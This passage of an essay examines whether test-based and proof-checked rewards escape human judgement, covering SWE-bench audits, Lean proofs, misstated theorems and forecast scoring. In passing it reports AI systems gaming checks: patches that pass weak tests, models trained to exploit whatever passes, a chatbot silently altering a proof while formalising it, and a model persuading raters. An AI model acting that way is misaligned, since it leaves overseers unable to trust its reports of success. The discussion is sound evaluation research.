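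The second claim depends on the specification, the human decision about what counts as success in the tests. Wu and colleagues call a patch "plausible" if it passes a given set of tests, and "correct" only if it does what the software is meant to do wherever people use it. No finite set of tests covers every such use, and someone also has to decide the right output for each input the tests do cover.

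### A right answer rejected and a wrong one accepted

Django, a toolkit for building websites, has a component that lets visitors choose a date from menus. Someone filed an issue because it crashed when a request contained an enormous year, month or day. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) uses the resulting task as an example of a test that is too narrow. The developer's fix catches the error and returns the text "0-0-0", and the test requires exactly that text, but the issue doesn't specify what to return. A fix that returned whatever the visitor submitted, as the component already does with other invalid dates, would also stop the crash and arguably be more consistent with the rest of the code, but it would fail the test.

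SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, provides an example of the opposite error. When simplification was turned off, creating the point (1, 2) wrongly produced an error message saying that imaginary coordinates are not permitted. The developers corrected the faulty check, while an AI tool called CodeStory wrote a patch that skips the check whenever simplification is off. CodeStory's patch makes (1, 2) work and passes the tests. But Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) showed in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that it also accepts a point with an imaginary coordinate, which the developers' version correctly rejects.

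The second mistake is easier to prove. A first-year student could run one line of code to show that CodeStory's patch breaks a rule that SymPy's developers had already written into their error message. Running the Django test can't show that the test is too narrow, because running it shows only that the patch failed. As Aggarwal and Hu point out, a patch may fail because it is wrong or because the test is, and to find out which, someone has to read the issue and decide what it left unspecified.

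For the same reason, passing the tests isn't necessary for a fix to be correct, contrary to *SWE-ABS* (2026), which calls the tests necessary but not sufficient. The Django fix is correct by any reasonable reading of the issue, yet it fails the tests.

### What the audits found

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove bad tasks from SWE-bench. It hired 93 software developers, and three of them independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks for unfair tests and vague descriptions. OpenAI kept 500 tasks and released them as SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies then widely used to report their progress.

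In early 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of these 500 tasks, choosing those that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced implementation details that a correct fix need not share. In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description never mentioned. One of these tasks came from a patch that fixed three issues, but the model received the text of only one. The remaining 5.1% had other faults. OpenAI attributes the whole 59.4% to flawed tests in its summary, but in the body of the report it blames "test design and/or problem description". For the task with three issues, "problem description" is the fairer explanation, since the tests would have been reasonable if the model had been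 told about all three.

The 59.4% figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because selecting tasks that a model often failed raises the share of faulty ones, as it did in Humanity's Last Exam. But 59.4% of the 138 selected tasks is 82, so if OpenAI's reviewers are right, at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty. Epoch AI has estimated the share at only 5–10%.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark. In July it published an audit of that benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which resulted in 200 tasks being judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and formed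 a view before seeing the filter's analysis. This review put the number of broken tasks at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. Nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same scrutiny, so any faults the filter missed would raise the figure.

Aggarwal and Hu's November 2026 audit covers every task in both benchmarks but checks only for tests that are too strict. They asked two language models to imagine competent developers who had read the issue but not the tests, and to judge whether every correct fix those developers might write would pass. They counted a task as too strict only if both models answered no. On tasks already classified from earlier evidence, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

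| Audit | Tasks examined | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 of 500 in Verified, chosen because o3 often failed them | At least six engineers per task | 59.4% faulty |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 286 of 731 in Pro, chosen by an automated filter | Five engineers per task | 249 broken (34.1% of all 731) |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | The same 286 | AI agents and a researcher | 200 broken (27.4% of all 731) |
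| Aggarwal and Hu, November 2026 | All 500 in Verified and all 731 in Pro | Two language models | Tests too strict in 23% and 35% |

A language model's opinion of a test is as open to doubt as its other opinions, so Aggarwal and Hu also checked the flags by running code. They had a model loosen the flagged tests in Verified, then reran 2,186 patches that had originally failed only the tests for the issue. Of these, 61% now passed. Loosening any test will let more patches through, so they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches rerun on those tests passed. The difference supports the flags, but the model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, and some of the patches that now pass may contain the very error that the old test checked for.

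If these flags are right, a programmer could fix all 500 issues in Verified correctly and still not get a perfect score. Suppose that on each of the 117 flagged tasks she has only an even chance of choosing the detail that the test requires. She would score about 88%, while a model that had memorised the developers' patches would score 100%.

Other researchers have looked for tests that are too weak. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer changed when fixing the issue. Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests on patches from three AI tools, and 7.8% of the patches that SWE-bench had counted as correct failed. They then generated new tests to compare the passing patches with the developer's fixes, and found that 29.6% behaved differently on some input. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly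 wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are incorrect. Yu and colleagues found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in Verified. In a SWE-bench task outside Verified, a curve-fitting function was supposed to handle missing data, but the test used only data with gaps in both variables, so a patch that failed when only one variable had gaps still passed.

### Would the maintainers accept it?

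The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes go into the software. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares tests with this kind of judgement. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large projects, and on average 38% of its attempts passed the developers' tests. The researchers then reviewed 15 attempts themselves and decided that none was ready to merge into the project. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. Only one of these had a fault in its core function, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix one of the four.

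These reviewers didn't maintain the projects, and 15 patches is a small sample. METR (2026) improved on both counts by asking four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who wrote each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 68%, to allow for how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' test scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates, and 35 points higher than their unadjusted ones. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different for current models.

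Which standard is closer to the truth depends on the reason for the rejection. METR asked the maintainers to choose among three reasons: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality. The first two are claims about what the program does. If a maintainer is right that a patch breaks something, some input that the tests missed will trigger the fault. A maintainer knows how people use the software and can see faults that nobody thought to test for, so on these points her rejection is good evidence against the patch, though not proof. The maintainers in the study couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, and METR doesn't report that anyone turned their objections into failing tests, as Wang and colleagues did with the SymPy patch.

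Complaints about poor quality are different. Some are predictions that the code will be hard to change later, which can turn out true or false. Others concern the project's own conventions, where the maintainers' endorsement largely makes the answer right, because a naming style is correct in a project if the project has adopted it. Tests provide very little evidence about either. The maintainers also rejected about 15 human patches that their projects had already accepted, which suggests that maintainers don't always agree among themselves.

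A maintainer's acceptance doesn't establish that the code works, either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at changes by AI agents that were meant to make software faster. Only one in nine came with a test of speed. For most of the merged changes, the accompanying tests also pass on the old, slow code, so they can't show that anything improved.

Later work on the same code can reveal faults that both the tests and the reviewer missed. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes an agent that had to make a scheduling program run under a newer version of Python. Its change passed the tests for that task and for the next one. At a later task, 8 of 10 tests failed because parts of the program still referred to names that no longer existed. The agent had repaired only the parts that the first tests exercised. A developer's version of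 the same change caused no such failure. The failure, like the growth of a missed cancer, did not depend on anyone's opinion of the agent's code.

### Moving the judge from the answer to the test

The case that verifiable rewards end the regress is strongest for the result of running a program. According to Premise 4, a label needs a further standard that somebody has vouched for. But we can check whether a program prints 7 for a given input by running it, and asking who approves of the 7 adds nothing. A sceptic can still doubt the computer, but that is quite different from doubting the taste of a panel of experts.

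Her better reply is that RLVR still requires someone to judge the test instead of the answer. The audits support this, because every reviewer who called a test too strict, including the two language models, had to decide what the issue required. On SWE-bench Pro, the engineers and the AI agents reviewed the same 286 tasks, and their counts of broken tasks differed by 49. The reward in RLVR is therefore verifiable only in the sense that anyone can check whether the answer passed the test.

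Still, moving to tests changes the conditions under which people judge, mostly for the better. Wen's raters judged after reading the model's arguments, and their error rate rose once the model had learned to argue. The Django developer wrote her test before any model attempted the task, so no model could have influenced it. But she had already seen her own answer, which is probably how "0-0-0" got into the test. OpenAI notes that developers generally write such tests to validate a specific change. Someone who wrote tests from the issue alone would be less likely to make this mistake.

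Judging in advance also doesn't prevent a model from passing a test by trial and error. During training, a model may make thousands of attempts and be rewarded for any that pass, including patches like CodeStory's. Wu and colleagues cite a study of two older repair programs in which wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. A weak test can therefore do more harm in training than in an examination, because the model learns to produce whatever passes.

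The judgement is also public. Anyone can read the line that requires "0-0-0" and object to it, whereas nobody could object to a rater's private reason for preferring one reply to another. But models also learn from public text, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the auditors had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. A pass like this shows that the model has learned what the developers chose, which by the definitions used here is closer to endorsement-tracking than to truth-tracking.

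Finally, a test applies the same judgement to every answer. Wang and colleagues note that a reviewer who rejects a patch has to start again when a slightly different one arrives, whereas a test can be reused. A mistake in the test therefore applies to every model that attempts the task, but so does a correction. Aggarwal and Hu could regrade 2,186 old patches without rerunning any agent, and anyone who later shows that one of their loosened tests is too lenient can tighten it and run it on the same patches.

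## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

CodeStory's faulty SymPy patch passed because the tests tried only a few of the points a user might create. A mathematical proof can cover every case at once, even when there are infinitely many. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) begins its history of computer proofs with Logic Theorist, a 1956 program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that could prove 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*. A proof assistant has the simpler task of checking proofs that a person or another program has written. Lean is currently the best known, and AI companies now use it to support their mathematical claims.

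The user first writes a formal statement, which is the claim in a language with an exact grammar. Then she, or a language model, writes a proof. Lean expands the proof into one long explicit expression and passes it to the kernel, a fairly small program that applies a fixed set of rules. Four of these rules are enough for the example below:

- A proof of "A and B" is a pair, with a proof of A and a proof of B.
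- A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.
- A proof of "for every *n*, ..." is a function that takes any *n* and returns a proof for that *n*.
- A proof of "there is a *p* such that ..." is a pair, with a particular *p* and a proof that it fits.

The kernel checks that each part of a proof fits where it is used. If *f* proves "if A, then B" and *a* proves A, the kernel accepts *f* applied to *a* as a proof of B. If *a* proves something else, the kernel rejects the whole proof. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive the accompanying explanation is, so a model can't get an invalid proof accepted by learning to argue, which is how Wen and colleagues' model convinced its raters.

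### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Suppose someone wants to state Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. In words, for every number *n* there is a prime *p* greater than *n*. She writes this in Lean:

```
theorem infinitely_many_primes :
    ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p, p > n → Nat.Prime p :=
  fun n => ⟨n, fun h => absurd h (Nat.lt_irrefl n)⟩
```

The last line is the proof, and the kernel accepts it. But the arrow means "if ... then", so the statement is that for every *n* there is some *p* that is prime *if* it is greater than *n*. Any *p* that isn't greater than *n* satisfies this, and the proof uses *n* itself. Deriving "*n* is prime" from "*n* is greater than *n*" is then easy, because no number is greater than itself and anything follows from a contradiction.

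The proof uses no property of primes. If we replace "prime" with "even prime", the same line proves a theorem that someone might well name `infinitely_many_even_primes`, although 2 is the only even prime. The author needed "and" (∧) where she put the arrow. With that change the short proof fails, and she has to supply something like Euclid's argument.

The kernel made no mistake here. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) gives the general rule in a table of research tools: a verdict from Lean establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the formal statement matches the author's claim.

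### What still rests on people

A theorem that Lean has accepted still depends on people for four things:

- The formal statement has to mean what the informal one means.
- The definitions it uses have to be right.
- The axioms have to be acceptable.
- The kernel has to be free of errors that would let a false proof through.

Misstatement is by far the most common failure. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that FormalConjectures, a public collection of open problems written in Lean, contained 3,604 statements on 2 October 2026 and had accepted 511 corrections to misstated ones. That is about one correction for every seven statements, though some statements may have needed more than one. The dataset's makers wrote their own 50 statements by hand and reviewed them, then had two AI models search for mistakes. The models found errors in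 11 of the 50. For 7 more, the original *Annals* paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which its theorem was false. The makers checked the models' findings themselves before changing anything, and nobody has reported a further misstatement since the release.

The risk grows when one system writes both the statement and the proof. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that converts whole research papers into Lean and may revise a statement while it looks for a proof. Adding an assumption makes a theorem easier to prove but weaker. Four experts compared the Lean versions of 20 papers with the originals and found 21 unfaithful statements in 7 of the papers, although Lean had accepted complete proofs of all 21.

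A simple precaution is to settle the statement before anyone tries to prove it. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a project in which two people other than the author must approve each statement before any proof is written. Other projects use a tool called comparator to confirm that a finished proof establishes the statement as written. This catches later tampering but can't show that the statement was right to begin with. On Lean's public leaderboard, people review new problems and comparator checks the solutions.

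Researchers can also probe a statement, as with the even primes. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a benchmark of research problems, tried simple automatic proofs on its statements, filling in the correct answer and then a wrong one. An easy proof with the wrong answer would have shown that a statement was badly written, but there were none. This probe finds only gross mistakes, so *OpenFrontiers* also took 50 problems with known solutions and confirmed that Lean could prove the statements with those solutions filled in.

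Definitions can mislead even when every symbol looks familiar. In Lean, taking 3 from 2 in the natural numbers gives 0, because subtraction has to return a natural number and none are negative. So "*a* − *b* + *b* = *a* for all natural numbers" is false, though it looks obvious, since 2 − 3 + 3 comes out as 3. People usually check a new definition by proving facts that should follow from it. For example, a definition of "prime" should make 7 prime and 1 not prime. Definitions in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, get a lot of this checking because thousands of other theorems use them, and some of those theorems would be unprovable if a definition were badly wrong, whereas a definition written last week for one paper has had almost no checking. The 511 corrections probably include many faulty definitions.

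Axioms are statements the kernel accepts without proof. Lean can list the axioms any theorem depends on, so it is easy to spot someone who has simply assumed the result. OpenFrontiers allows submissions to use only the three standard axioms, which include a version of the axiom of choice. Some mathematicians reject that axiom because it asserts that objects exist without giving a way to find them. It is harder to settle whether the standard axioms are consistent, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. Contradictions have turned up in respected systems before. Bertrand Russell found one in Gottlob Frege's logic in 1902, and Jean-Yves Girard found one in Per Martin-Löf's type theory, a distant relative of Lean's, soon after its first version appeared in 1971. Nobody has found one in Lean's type theory. If somebody did, anyone could check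 it by running the proof that 0 = 1, so the claim would need no endorsement.

Kernels have bugs too. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues, 2020) reports that people had found about one critical bug a year in the kernel of Coq, an older proof assistant now called Rocq. The main protection is a second kernel, written separately, that rechecks the same proof. Kernel bugs usually take a contrived proof to trigger, so they have done little known harm to mathematics. They may do somewhat more if developers train models to produce anything a kernel accepts, since a model in training will try contrived proofs that no mathematician would.

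### Solving an easier problem

Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In late 2025, the company Harmonic announced that its AI system, Aristotle, had solved number 124 and proved the answer in Lean. The problem had been open for almost 30 years.

The problem concerns sums of powers. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, for example, the question is whether every sufficiently large number can be made by adding powers of these bases, using each power of each base at most once. The answer depends partly on whether 1 counts as a power. If it does, each base has its own 1, and 15 is (9 + 1) + (4 + 1). If it doesn't, 15 can't be made. In 1996, Erdős and three co-authors published the harder version, which excludes 1 and can exclude other small powers too. Aristotle found a short proof of the version that allows 1, for every set of bases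 that meets a certain condition, but the harder version remained open.

This case is less clear-cut than the example with primes. Erdős also asked the question in later papers, where it is uncertain whether he meant to allow 1. Aristotle may have answered a question that Erdős did not mean to ask. Neither the kernel nor a vote among more mathematicians could settle which question he meant, but a letter from him explaining it might.

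Problems that are accidentally made easy by a misstatement will be over-represented among announced successes. Suppose a collection has 1,000 formal statements of open problems, 100 of them misstated in this way. If a model proves 2% of the faithful statements and 60% of the easy ones, it will have 18 real solutions and 60 spurious ones, so about three-quarters of its solutions will come from mistakes in the collection. Humanity's Last Exam had the opposite selection effect, because keeping the questions that models failed concentrated the wrong answer keys. In a collection of open problems, though, better models reduce the problem. If the model proves 30% of the faithful statements and still 60% of the easy ones, the spurious share falls to 18%.

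An earlier claim about Erdős problems failed because the solutions were already published, an issue unrelated to formal statements. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed.

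In October 2026, OpenAI made a much larger claim, announcing that a model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which is part of a Millennium Prize problem worth a million dollars. After the Lean code came out, Peter Woit argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the theorem falls short of what the prize requires. The official description of the problem says, "We specifically exclude weak-existence (compactness)" unless the solver also establishes further properties, and Woit says that OpenAI has proved existence only in this weak sense. Woit is a severe critic who calls the announcement fraudulent, but his argument doesn't depend on his standing, because a student who knew the terms could check it by comparing the theorem with the official description. In a later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit writes that the outside assessments of the pure Yang–Mills material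 were mainly checks that the Lean code agrees with the claims in ordinary language.

### A checked theorem and an unchecked paper

Even when the formal theorem is the right one, the written proof may still differ from the proof that Lean checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, begin with a school-level claim, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a wrong proof, which factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 this equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the result, so someone who saw only the word "verified" would think the wrong proof had passed.

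Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, with its Lean version. OpenAI had announced in September 2026 that solutions can "blow up", or become infinite, in finite time, which would settle another of the Millennium problems. A lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order *m* by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The nearest Lean theorem uses *m* + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean code give different bounds on the same integral, using different arguments.

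The critics say that Lean's verdict gives no assurance about the paper's intermediate steps, which need the same peer review as any other proof, but they don't say that the paper is wrong. The Lean proof reached its conclusion without the stronger lemma. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the code does reflect a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. This matters more to someone who wants to cite Lemma 8.6 than to someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true.

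Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide for any program whether it will ever stop. Because the result covers all possible texts, it rules out a general automatic check of faithfulness, and people will have to go on judging some cases individually. This can work, just as programmers can see that many particular programs stop. The critics found the extra derivative by reading the paper and the code side by side, with some help from a chatbot.

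### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a large set of results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Only some results had Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites the repository's figure that about 42% of the main results have been formalised. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative said about 50% had been released without full verification. The two figures are not quite consistent, perhaps because they count different things.

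A Lean file in the repository does not always prove the headline result. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examines 38 of the families and lists 19 in which the headline result is labelled as formalised. Its count rests largely on the repository's files and descriptions, and for two of the 19, including one about the Riemann zeta function, the inspection covered only part of the result. In five other families, the Lean files covered a companion result or supporting lemmas but not the headline result. Counting Lean files would therefore give a higher number than counting the main theorems the kernel had accepted. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI had published in August, was easier to assess because all ten of its results came with Lean proofs.

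Within a day of releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others. A reader can easily miss a sign error on page 60, but the kernel would not have accepted an argument that depended on one.

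Mathematicians have mostly asked for more checking and better explanation. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but expects some errors, possibly serious, and worries about the majority that have no Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks the company should have started with the verified manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a prominent user of Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory. He found seven of them notable, and only one had been formally verified. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Michael Douglas of Harvard said their publication began a new era.

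These reactions mix doubts about truth with complaints about quality, much like the maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches. A Lean proof can resolve doubts about whether a theorem is true even if the paper is unreadable, but it doesn't help a mathematician who wants to know why the theorem holds or whether it was worth proving. The release may eventually allow a good estimate of what the kernel adds, if somebody counts how many formalised and unformalised results turn out to be false.

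### Answers without proofs

Epoch AI's FrontierMath shows how errors can get into a benchmark when there is no proof to check. Mathematicians wrote each problem to have a definite answer, often a number, and a program compares a model's answer with the stored one. A mistake in the author's working can make the stored answer wrong. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Some of these may have needed correction only because their wording was unclear, so the share of wrong answers may be lower. Even so, 42% is a high rate for questions that professional mathematicians wrote and others reviewed, and other expert-written examinations have a similar record.

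Requiring a Lean proof of each answer would remove most errors of calculation, because an author couldn't prove a wrong answer. The formal statement could still misstate the problem, and writing the proofs would take considerable work. Epoch AI has since built FrontierMath Erdős, a test that asks for formal proofs on 68 open Erdős problems. Epoch lists the extra burden of formalising a result among the test's limitations. A model that found the right idea but couldn't write it in Lean would score nothing, so requiring formal proof can miss a discovery, whereas checking against a stored answer can give credit for a mistake.

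### Proof as a social process

A sceptic might reply that mathematics has always depended on endorsement. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), one mathematician writing about the October release observes that people have agreed on mathematical truth by consensus for centuries. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), by Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, made the classic argument from this consensus, in an attack on a plan to make software reliable by proving programs correct.

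"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) argues that mathematicians almost never write out a complete formal proof. They come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to others, simplify it and use the result in their own work, which tends to expose faulty theorems. A formal verification of a program is so long and tedious that nobody shares it this way, so it never goes through the process that makes theorems believable. The paper adds that what people want from a program is informal while the program is formal, so someone has to translate one into the other by informal means.

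James Fetzer, who had his own doubts about program verification, replied in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that social processes determine which proofs mathematicians *take* to be valid but do not make a proof valid. In the terms used earlier, De Millo and colleagues had evidence for the origin claim and perhaps for part of the knowledge claim, but none for the constitution claim.

Later events also count against the claim that people can't come to trust a proof they haven't read. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. The proof relied heavily on computer calculation. Twelve referees spent about four years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but they ran out of energy before they could finish checking it. Hales then led a project that checked the whole argument with proof assistants, finishing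 in 2014, and few mathematicians have doubted it since. The social process can also miss errors when it works normally, as it did with the seven papers in the *Annals*, one of the most selective journals in mathematics, whose theorems lacked a necessary assumption.

De Millo and colleagues were right about the step from informal to formal, though. The Aristotle and Yang–Mills cases both depend on it, and the people assessing them have had to read statements and compare meanings. The developer who wrote "0-0-0" into the Django test took the same kind of step, so it isn't unique to proof. Proof differs in how little else it leaves people to judge. For a 1,147-page argument, they may need to check only the definitions and a statement short enough for a few specialists to read in an afternoon.

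### Carroll's Tortoise

An older puzzle is aimed at the steps themselves. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), Lewis Carroll has Achilles present an argument from Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are things that are equal to the same.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but doesn't yet accept Z. To move him, Achilles asks him to accept a further claim (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C and writes it down, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then adds another claim (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts and writes down D too, but still not Z. They continue this way until Achilles' notebook is full, and the Tortoise never accepts Z.

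The usual lesson is that a rule of inference is different from a premise. Accepting a rule means being ready to draw the conclusion, and no list of accepted sentences can substitute for drawing it. Lean's design reflects this distinction. A user can add C and D as assumptions, but nothing follows until the kernel applies one assumption to another, and the instruction to do so is part of the program rather than a line in the proof.

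The Tortoise's demand resembles premise 4 of the regress, which requires a further standard behind every standard. Carroll's story suggests that such a demand can't be met in any subject, and that we shouldn't treat the failure as a discovery about labels. A sceptic can still ask why we should draw conclusions by this rule rather than another. Any argument for the rule will probably use it, which is the circular horn of the trilemma. But a pathologist who reasons "cells like these mean cancer, and these are cells like that, so this is cancer" takes the same step as Achilles. If the puzzle undermines the kernel, it also undermines her diagnosis and anything a rater infers about a chatbot's answer.

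### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) questions whether there is any fact about which rule someone is following. Kripke draws the argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein without quite endorsing it. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and you now work out 68 + 57 and get 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant *quus*, which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, the answer that fits your past meaning is 5.

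Your earlier sums don't refute him, because they fit both rules. Saying that you learned a general method, such as counting out two heaps and then counting them together, doesn't help, because he can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Your disposition to answer 125 doesn't refute him either. People are also disposed to make mistakes, so a disposition shows what you will say, not what you ought to say. You also have no disposition to answer when the numbers are too long to read in a lifetime.

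Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about you settles whether you mean addition by "plus". He offers instead conditions for saying that someone means addition, chiefly that her answers agree often enough with the community's. Kripke warns against reading this as a version of the claim that truth is endorsement, because the conditions cover when we may say what a person means and don't define the sum of 68 and 57 as whatever most people would answer.

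Relying on a computer, including the kernel, doesn't solve the problem. A machine can break down, and Kripke points out that its physical behaviour alone doesn't determine which program it is supposed to be running. We would have to appeal to its designer's intentions, which were already in doubt.

Simon Blackburn objected in *The Individual Strikes Back* (1984) that if agreement with past use can't determine what one person means, it can't determine what a community means either. The community's sums so far are also finite in number, so they also fit some variant of quus with a larger threshold. John McDowell, writing in the same year, rejected an earlier step, the sceptic's assumption that understanding a rule always consists in interpreting it, which leaves every interpretation in need of another. McDowell reads Wittgenstein as rejecting this assumption and holding that someone trained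 in a practice can simply grasp what the rule requires. His reply resembles the usual response to Carroll. It won't satisfy anyone who wants that grasp explained in other terms, but McDowell thinks this is too much to ask.

Whichever reply is best, the argument can't reduce a Lean proof to mere endorsement without also casting doubt on endorsement. A rater's past verdicts fit both "approves of true answers" and "approves of true answers until next Tuesday, and of long ones afterwards". If there is no fact about which rule the kernel follows, there is also no fact about what the rater endorses. If communal agreement is enough for us to say what the rater approves of, we can say on the same basis that the kernel added correctly.

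## Forecasts scored after the event

Suppose someone asks a model in March whether a bill will become law by the end of December. There is no expert label for the model to copy, because nobody knows the answer yet, including the person who will score the forecast. When the deadline arrives, the bill will either have become law or not, whatever anyone predicted.

Scoring forecasts against later events seems to be the best way out of the regress, because a forecaster can borrow other people's opinions but those opinions don't decide whether she was right. Human judgement still enters when somebody words the question, a specification problem that software tests also have. It enters again when somebody looks at what happened and records "yes" or "no", which forecasters call resolving the question.

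### Why an honest probability scores best

Forecasters usually give probabilities, and the most common way to grade them is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. If *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is (*p* − *o*)². Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

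Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but reports *r*. The score she should expect is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Her report affects only (*r* − *p*)², which is zero when she reports what she believes. If she believes 70%, her expected score is 0.21 if she reports 70%, 0.25 if she reports 50% and 0.30 if she reports 100%. A rule that always makes the honest report the best one is called strictly proper. Some reasonable-looking rules are not strictly proper. For example, if the score were the distance between forecast and outcome, her expected score would be 0.7 − 0.4*r*, and she would do best by reporting 100%. A rater who likes confident answers creates much the same incentive.

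Even a proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecaster wants a good average, and a contest with a prize for first place gives her a different aim. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for questions that all depend on one election. In the extreme case, the election is a coin toss and settles every answer. Honest forecasters say 50% on every question and score 0.25. A gambler who assumes that one party will win scores 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Her average of 0.5 is twice as bad as theirs, but she comes first in half the contests she enters.

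An outcome also labels the event, not the probability. Rain after a forecast of 30% doesn't show that 30% was wrong. Suppose one forecaster correctly says 70% on a series of unrelated questions and another says 80%. The first forecaster's score is better by only 0.01 per question on average, and luck moves the difference by about 0.09 on a typical question. Her lead would take roughly 340 questions to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for taking such a difference seriously.

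### Predicting the resolver

The score depends on what the resolver records. Suppose he reverses the true result with probability ε. He records "yes" if the event happens and he gets it right, or if it doesn't happen and he gets it wrong, so the probability of a recorded "yes" is

*p*(1 − ε) + (1 − *p*)ε = *p*(1 − 2ε) + ε.

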